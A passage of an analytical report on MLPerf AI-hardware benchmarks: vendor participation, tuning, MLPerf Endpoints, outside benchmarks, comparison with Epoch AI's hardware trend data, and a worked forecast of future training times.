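HPCwire (2022) noted that NVIDIA was the only company that had run every closed test in every round. Other companies' incomplete coverage of the tests is still a problem. According to The Decoder, only NVIDIA submitted results for all the new models and scenarios in Inference v6.0. Koparkar reports that NVIDIA's platform was the only one with results on every test in Training v6.1.

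NVIDIA counts 291 MLPerf wins since 2018, nine times as many as all other submitters combined. That total is hard to interpret without knowing how many of those wins came against a serious rival.

Participation has grown, which partly answers the objection. MLCommons (2026) described industry participation in Training v6.0 as a record, and 快科技 reported 95 results from 24 organisations. However, many submitters are server makers and cloud companies that use NVIDIA's chips. Their entries make the results for those chips more credible, because separate teams have obtained them on separate machines, but add little information about other chips. The best-result line in MLPerf Training therefore mostly shows NVIDIA's progress, and would not show a rival that improved faster but did not enter.

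The cost of entering probably keeps some small firms out. Only MLCommons members and test partners can submit results for review. Submitters need engineers to tune the system, attend meetings and review another company's code, and they need machine time for repeated runs. The maker of a new chip also has to write fast software for every model it enters, while a server company can start from NVIDIA's code.

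MLCommons has reduced some of the work of submitting. It lets training submitters borrow each other's settings, and in 2022 it shortened the inference tests. David Kanter, a co-founder of MLCommons, said in HPCwire's *Nvidia Dominates MLPerf Inference, Qualcomm also Shines, Where’s Everybody Else?* (2022) that nearly every test could then run in under ten minutes. Small organisations do take part. KRAI and the University of Florida both entered Training v6.1, but they used NVIDIA's platform.

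### Expert tuning and ordinary users

Ordinary users may not reach MLPerf speeds, because vendors assign specialists to tune each entry. For example, after NVIDIA improved its software's speed on DeepSeek-R1, a customer still using the software from six months earlier would have had only about 37% of the newer speed on the same hardware.

The published code helps close this gap. *Reproducing the AMD MLPerf Inference v6.0 Submission Result* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026) gives step-by-step instructions for repeating AMD's results on other vendors' systems. Nine of AMD's partners submitted results in that round, and The Decoder reported that their scores were within 4% of AMD's own. This is good evidence that AMD's results do not depend on one specially prepared machine, but weaker evidence about the results typical users would get, because the partners are hardware specialists with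 a commercial interest in doing well.

If users always get 60% of the speed that vendors reach by tuning for the benchmark, a trend line overstates users' speed but shows the correct rate of improvement. The rate is wrong only if that percentage changes, for example because vendors start to put much more effort into a benchmark than into the software their customers use.

### MLPerf Endpoints

MLPerf Endpoints is meant to bring the tests closer to real services. MLCommons released a demonstration version, v0.5, on 19 March 2026, with results from AMD, Google, Intel, KRAI and NVIDIA, and v0.7 on 28 July. NVIDIA dates the first v1.0 results to 9 November. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives 23 November, but NVIDIA cited v1.0 results on 16 November, so 9 November is more likely.

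In the test MLCommons (2026) describes, a small program sends requests to the web address of an AI service, which can run on a company's own machines or in a managed cloud. The submitter repeats the test with different numbers of simultaneous requests to produce a curve showing how total throughput changes with the speed each user gets. The chart connects the measured points with steps instead of a smooth line because performance can drop sharply between two points, for example when memory runs out.

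Submitters can add results at any time instead of waiting for a submission round. MLCommons says that peer review and audits will remain. Its *MLPerf Endpoints* explains that it also wants vendors to be able to use the results in product launches. Frequent results help track progress, but vendors can now also choose when to publish.

According to NVIDIA (2026), v1.0 of the benchmark checks the agents' work by comparing their tool calls with reference answers during the timed runs. A separate accuracy test uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems.

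NVIDIA's main v1.0 claim is that its new Vera Rubin system delivers over ten times the throughput per kilowatt of the GB300 on Kimi K3, a large open model. When NVIDIA published the claim on 16 November, MLCommons had verified the GB300 result but not the Vera Rubin one, so the ratio was provisional.

Vera Rubin's advantage over GB300 also depends heavily on the conditions. At the required minimum of 50 tokens per second for each user, 32 Vera Rubin chips produced 41,414 tokens per second for 1,024 simultaneous requests, while 48 GB300 chips produced 2,210 for 48 requests. Vera Rubin therefore produced 28 times as much per chip and about 11 times as much per kilowatt of provisioned power. But in Training v6.1 it was at most twice as fast per chip, and HardverFokusz.hu reported a lead of 95% in Inference v6.1.

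A likely reason is that the GB300 system could serve only a few users at the required speed. The spacing of the measured points may also have exaggerated the ratio. The GB300 run gave each user 56.2 tokens per second, so a run closer to the required 50 might have served more users.

A single system's results depend heavily on how many requests it handles at once. Nexithon Technologies reported that Vera Rubin produced 48,929 tokens per second with 1,536 simultaneous requests, but each user got only about 32. With five requests, each user got about 161, but the total fell to 804. Measuring a trend with Endpoints therefore requires comparing results for the same model at the same speed per user.

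Vendors have also helped design the benchmark. AMD (2026) described its part in developing Endpoints, and The Decoder noted that NVIDIA's push for it suited the company's plans for Vera Rubin. MLCommons' *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* (2026) credits employees of NVIDIA, AMD, Dell and KRAI with creating tests for that round. There is a case for involving vendors. Reddi and colleagues argued in 2019 that earlier benchmarks had produced no consensus because system designers had no industry-wide role in them. MLCommons' rules require an advisory board to approve new tests and encourage working groups to seek opinions from non-submitters, but vendors could still favour workloads that suit their next product.

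### Benchmarks run by outsiders

An outside tester can include a chip without waiting for its maker to submit results. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, does this with InferenceX. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a version from August that adds long coding sessions with AI agents. It runs continuously on more than 1,000 chips, including several generations from both NVIDIA and AMD. SemiAnalysis publishes the code and logs and checks accuracy at every measured point. It mostly uses public software and recommended settings, so its results should be closer to what customers get.

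InferenceX is not fully independent of vendors. Engineers from NVIDIA and AMD contributed to it, and developers have used it as a target for more than 70 improvements to public software. These improvements are also tuning for a benchmark, but customers can use them. Coverage is still incomplete, since Google's TPUs were due to be added only later in the year.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and services, also has a hardware benchmark called AgentPerf, and Koparkar reports that Vera Rubin leads on it. The company tests accuracy too, because a provider can make a model faster by making it less accurate. Its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compared 103 commercial services with copies of the same models that the company ran itself, and found that 24 of the services were significantly less accurate.

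| Benchmark | Who runs the tests | How often | What vendors contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLPerf Training and Inference | Submitters | About two rounds a year each | Systems, code, test design and peer review |
| MLPerf Endpoints | Submitters | At any time | Systems, code, test design and peer review |
| InferenceX | SemiAnalysis | Continuously | Code and software improvements |
| Endpoint Accuracy Index | Artificial Analysis | In numbered versions | The services being tested |

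InferenceX is the most useful of these for checking an MLPerf inference trend, because the tester can keep running older chips after their makers have stopped submitting results for them. If MLPerf results show a jump that InferenceX results do not, the cause may be a new entrant, a larger cluster or special tuning. InferenceX does not test training, so it can't be used to check MLPerf Training results in this way.

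## How do MLPerf results compare with Epoch AI's trend data for forecasting?

A forecaster usually needs both sources, because they measure different things. Epoch AI tracks chips' specifications and prices, and how many chips companies have bought. MLPerf measures how fast whole systems finish a fixed job. The best MLPerf training times improved much faster than chip specifications did, mainly because submitters used more chips, so those times are a poor guide to progress in the chips themselves.

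### How Epoch AI builds its series

Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* is a database of more than 180 accelerators. Epoch AI takes each chip's speed from the maker's datasheet and its release price from sources such as news coverage and price archives. From these data, Epoch AI's *peak performance hardware on different precisions* estimates that peak 16-bit FLOP/s has grown 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years. The Stanford AI Index reported 43% in its 2025 edition. Over a decade, 36% a year compounds to about 22-fold growth, and 43% to about 36-fold.

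Sales are harder to measure because few companies publish them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes how the organisation estimates them from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the media. Epoch AI then divides the total performance of all the chips sold in a quarter by the total spent on them. Suppose buyers purchase 100 old chips at $25,000 each and 100 new ones at $40,000 each that are three times as fast. The average performance per dollar is then about 1.5 times that of the old chip, although the new chip alone gives almost 1.9 times. The average keeps rising as buyers switch to the new chip, even if nobody releases a better one.

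Epoch AI's *chip performance per dollar* estimates that performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. The cost of a given amount of performance therefore falls about 33% a year, close to the 30% in the AI Index's 2025 edition. But growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, and then performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. The interval comes from just 12 quarters of data that include one such jump, so it probably understates the uncertainty about the next few years.

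Epoch AI's prices are also rough, because it uses a single price for most chips and values Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, which is less than an outside buyer would pay.

| Quantity | Epoch AI's rate | Closest MLPerf measure |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit FLOP/s per chip | 36% a year | Accelerator-minutes on one workload |
| Chip performance per dollar | 49% a year since 2023 (36–66%) | None, since results have no common price |
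| Energy efficiency of leading chips | 40% a year | Throughput per kilowatt in MLPerf Endpoints |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold a year since 2024 | None |
| Total AI computing capacity | 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (2.7–4.1) | None |
| Computation used to train frontier language models | 5-fold a year since 2020 | None |

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the figure for total capacity, and *global ai compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's work, gives its 90% interval. The figure may be slightly too high because the data start in 2022 for NVIDIA and Google but only in 2024 for other makers.

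More recent data point to slower growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, shows quarterly sales of computing power growing 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total stock will eventually settle near 2.5-fold a year too. Over three years, growth of 3.3-fold a year compounds to 36-fold, and 2.5-fold a year to 16-fold. Epoch AI also sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before NVIDIA's Rubin chips, which had not appeared in its reported sales by July.

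### Putting the two sources on one scale

The AI Index's 32-fold speed-up in image classification took place between December 2018 and November 2022, a rate of about 2.4-fold a year. Over the same 3.9 years, growth of 43% a year in peak FLOP/s compounds to only about 4-fold, which leaves a factor of about 8 unexplained. With Epoch AI's newer rate of 36%, the unexplained factor is nearly 10.

More accelerators can explain most of it. The top systems used about seven times as many in 2021 as in 2018. If they achieved 70% of the ideal speed-up, the extra chips made training about five times as fast. Better software, networks and number formats would need to make it only another 1.6 times as fast, which is plausible because software alone made NVIDIA's A100 about 2.5 times as fast in two years. This split is rough, since the sevenfold increase is an average across all tasks and stops a year early.

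The smooth trend also doesn't show which chips the record systems used. Epoch AI lists a peak of about 120 trillion 16-bit operations per second for NVIDIA's V100 (2017) and about 310 trillion for the A100 (2020). The much faster H100 didn't come out until September 2022. The last record probably came from chips of the A100's generation. If so, peak speed per chip rose only about 2.6-fold, and the remaining factor was about 12.

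Large AI clusters outside MLPerf have grown similarly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, or grew about 2.5-fold a year. It attributes this to 1.6-fold yearly growth in both the number of chips and the performance per chip. Each year, hardware costs grew 1.9-fold and power needs doubled.

A forecaster who treats the 2.4-fold rate as chip progress is also assuming that budgets and power supplies will keep growing. That greatly overstates progress for a laboratory with a fixed number of chips. Over five years, 2.4-fold a year compounds to about 80-fold, while 36% a year gives less than 5-fold.

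Accelerator-minutes give a much fairer comparison. By that measure, the linked language-model results improved about 1.7-fold a year up to November 2026. NVIDIA then nearly halved the DeepSeek-V3 training time on 1,024 chips by replacing GB300s with Vera Rubin. Including that result raises the rate to about 2.7-fold a year.

Both rates are well above the 36% growth in specifications, partly because MLPerf results also reflect better software and the move to 4-bit numbers. The rates cover a short period with several product launches, so neither is a safe basis for a forecast five years ahead.

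### Where the two sources disagree, and why

Epoch AI's series tracks hardware specifications, which do not change when software improves. Digital Applied's *MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026) lists NVIDIA's figures for DeepSeek-V3 on Blackwell, which rose from about 1,088 trillion operations per second per chip in November 2025 to 1,648 trillion in June 2026. NVIDIA describes this as a 1.3-fold gain, although the two numbers imply 1.5-fold. Epoch AI's series would show no gain, because the hardware was the same. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* describes peak operations per second as an imperfect proxy for real performance.

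Epoch AI has started to address this for inference. Its *AI chips* lists a new index, published in November 2026, that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. MLPerf Endpoints can partly check such estimates because it measures agents' work directly, though only on the systems that vendors enter.

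Combining MLPerf results with Epoch AI's chip prices gives a rough cost per run, which neither source provides alone. A $40,000 chip that lasts four years costs about 1.9 cents a minute. At that rate, CoreWeave's Llama 3.1 405B run in v6.0, which took 40,000 accelerator-minutes, used about $760 of chip time. Epoch AI's prices cover only the chip or its module, so a full estimate would add servers, networking and electricity.

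Published estimates of energy-efficiency growth disagree. Rahman estimated in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that efficiency doubles every two years, or grows about 30-fold in a decade. Stanford HAI described leading chips in 2026 as about ten times as efficient as those of a decade earlier, which is growth of 26% a year. A forecast should allow for both rates. Vera Rubin's tenfold gain per kilowatt in MLPerf Endpoints does not justify forecasting faster growth in general, because it depended on a demanding speed requirement that the older system could barely meet.

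Of the two sources, only Epoch AI's data can show how much computing power exists. MLPerf results could include a faster chip even if its maker had sold only a few thousand of them.

### Algorithmic progress and AlgoPerf

If researchers invent a more efficient model design, Closed entries cannot use it. MLCommons may later adopt the design as a new workload, but that starts a new series, so the gain never appears in the trend. Closed results include only small algorithmic gains, such as better learning rates and ways to train with 4-bit numbers.

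Growth in peak FLOP/s excludes large gains from better algorithms. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI researchers estimated that the computation needed to reach a given language-model quality halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a reduction of about 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The study predates reasoning models, and Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard gives no newer rate. If this progress continued alongside 36% annual growth in peak FLOP/s, each year's chips could do the equivalent of about 3.8 times as much training as the previous year's.

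MLCommons measures part of this progress with a separate benchmark, *AlgoPerf*, which keeps the hardware the same and compares training algorithms, such as the rules for updating a model's weights. It has eight workloads, each with a fixed dataset, model, loss function and target. Entrants must train all eight without special settings for any of them. Each run also has a time limit. A ResNet-50 run, for example, has 63,008 seconds (about 17.5 hours) to get the error rate below 22.6%.

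The score depends on how close an algorithm comes to the fastest entry on each workload. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* describes a curve that shows the share of workloads an algorithm finishes within a given multiple of the fastest time. If an algorithm is fastest on four of eight workloads and takes twice as long as the fastest entry on the other four, its curve starts at 50% and reaches 100% at a multiple of two. The score is the area under the curve.

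An algorithm's score can therefore fall just because a rival improves. To measure a trend, a forecaster should use the raw training times. Even these would miss much algorithmic progress, because AlgoPerf does not allow better models or data.

### How forecasters have used MLPerf

Public forecasts of MLPerf speeds seem to be rare. The clearest uses of MLPerf are two questions from 2022, and both were about companies' participation and wins:

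- RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Google score more wins than any other submitter* (2022) asked about the next training round. Google had won five tests in June and NVIDIA three. The 27 forecasters gave Google a 23% chance of leading again, and it did not.
- RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many total unique AI systems will Baidu and Alibaba submit* (2022) drew 24 forecasters. They gave a 57% chance to between five and nine systems and 34% to four or fewer. The answer was four or fewer.

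The two questions show that an outcome can depend on whether companies decide to enter MLPerf, and hardware trends do not predict those decisions. Two questions are too few to show how well people forecast MLPerf results.

Open Philanthropy (2023) analysed a larger set of AI questions it had commissioned from the forecasting site Metaculus. Of the 111 questions, 69 had clear answers by June 2023, and none of those 69 used MLPerf. The hardware questions covered supercomputers, the largest training runs and GPU price-performance. The median forecast of GPU price-performance for January 2022 was almost three times too high, after shortages had pushed up prices. A shortage could also make forecasts based on Epoch AI's 49% trend too high over a year or two.

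Models of AI timelines also tend to use prices. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model estimates when developers could afford enough computation to train transformative AI. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compared the model's assumptions about hardware prices, willingness to spend and algorithmic efficiency with forecasts from a 2022 tournament. Epoch AI's data can be used directly in such a model. MLPerf results could inform a smaller part of it by showing whether real training runs get closer to a chip's peak speed over time.

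### A worked forecast

A forecast of the best training time needs separate estimates for cluster size and speed per chip. Llama 3.1 405B offers a test with a known answer. In November 2025, the best time was 10 minutes on 5,120 chips. Someone forecasting the next round, seven months later, could have used rates that were already public:

1. Leading AI supercomputers gained 1.6-fold more chips a year, which gives 1.3-fold in seven months, or about 6,700 chips.
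2. The last doubling of chips had made training 1.88 times as fast. At the same efficiency, 1.3 times as many chips would make it about 1.28 times as fast.
3. Peak FLOP/s per chip grew 43% a year, which gives 1.23-fold in seven months.
4. The forecast is 10 ÷ (1.28 × 1.23), or about 6.3 minutes.

If the cluster had stayed the same and software had improved by 5%, the time would have been 9.5 minutes. If the cluster had doubled again and each chip had become 1.42 times as productive, as in the previous round, it would have been 3.7 minutes.

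The actual result was 7.07 minutes, so the central forecast was only about 10% too low. It was this close because two errors mostly cancelled out. The record system had 8,192 chips, many more than forecast, and its speed per chip was about 8% below what would be expected with no technical progress. Microsoft had used the older GB200 for that system. Digital Applied reports that the GB300 was about 1.5 times as fast on this workload with the same number of chips, so a GB300 cluster of that size might have finished in under five minutes. Forecasters should record their estimate for each part, such as chip count and speed per chip, because otherwise an accurate total may lead them to trust estimates that were wrong.

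MLCommons then dropped Llama 3.1 405B, so a current forecast has to use another workload. NVIDIA's 4.14-minute DeepSeek-V3 result on 1,024 Vera Rubin chips is a good starting point. Rojas (2026), in *A new Nvidia chip rack beat six of seven industry benchmarks*, reported that Vera Rubin fell short of one record. That record was probably for DeepSeek-V3, which 8,192 GB300s had already trained in 2.02 minutes.

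The next round is likely to come in mid-2027, and cluster size is the main uncertainty. In November 2025, NVIDIA's fastest GB300 entries used 512 chips, but CoreWeave entered 8,192 of them one round later. *MLPerf Training v6.1* (Schilling, 2026) reported NVIDIA clusters of up to 10,240 GPUs, so a similar jump in cluster size is plausible for Vera Rubin.

Larger clusters will lose efficiency. According to times listed by Wccftech, doubling the number of chips from 4,096 to 8,192 made GB300 systems 1.53 times as fast on DeepSeek-V3, but GB200 systems 1.31 times as fast. The table assumes three successive doublings of Vera Rubin chips multiply speed by 1.8, 1.6 and 1.4. It also assumes software makes each chip 1.2 times as fast, a little less than the 1.3-fold gain NVIDIA reported for Blackwell over roughly six months.

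| Largest Vera Rubin cluster | Judged probability | Forecast time |
|---|---|---|
| About 2,048 chips or fewer | 25% | 1.9 minutes or more |
| About 4,096 chips | 35% | 1.2 minutes |
| About 8,192 chips or more | 40% | 0.9 minutes or less |

The central forecast is about 1.2 minutes, with an 80% range of roughly 0.8 to 2.2 minutes. The upper end covers the possibility that nobody enters a large Vera Rubin cluster in the round and an older system sets the best time.

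### How to resolve the question

The question should be about the fastest Closed result in the next round, on any hardware, and should specify whether preview and research systems count. It should name the round instead of a month. Results for both RAND questions were expected in early December 2022, but the questions resolved in mid-November. A fixed date for checking the results, such as 30 days after publication, would prevent disputes over later corrections.

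If MLCommons retires the workload, the question should be void. Using the last published time instead would reward people for predicting MLCommons' schedule, and using the replacement workload would compare two different jobs. The question should also be void if MLCommons changes the quality target or declares new results incompatible with old ones. Under this rule, a question asked in June 2026 about the next Llama 3.1 405B time would have been void by November.

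A separate forecasting question can cover whether a benchmark will be retired. MLCommons dropped two of seven workloads in v6.1, but it added DeepSeek-V3 only in June 2026, so the chance that it drops DeepSeek-V3 in the next round is probably closer to 10%.
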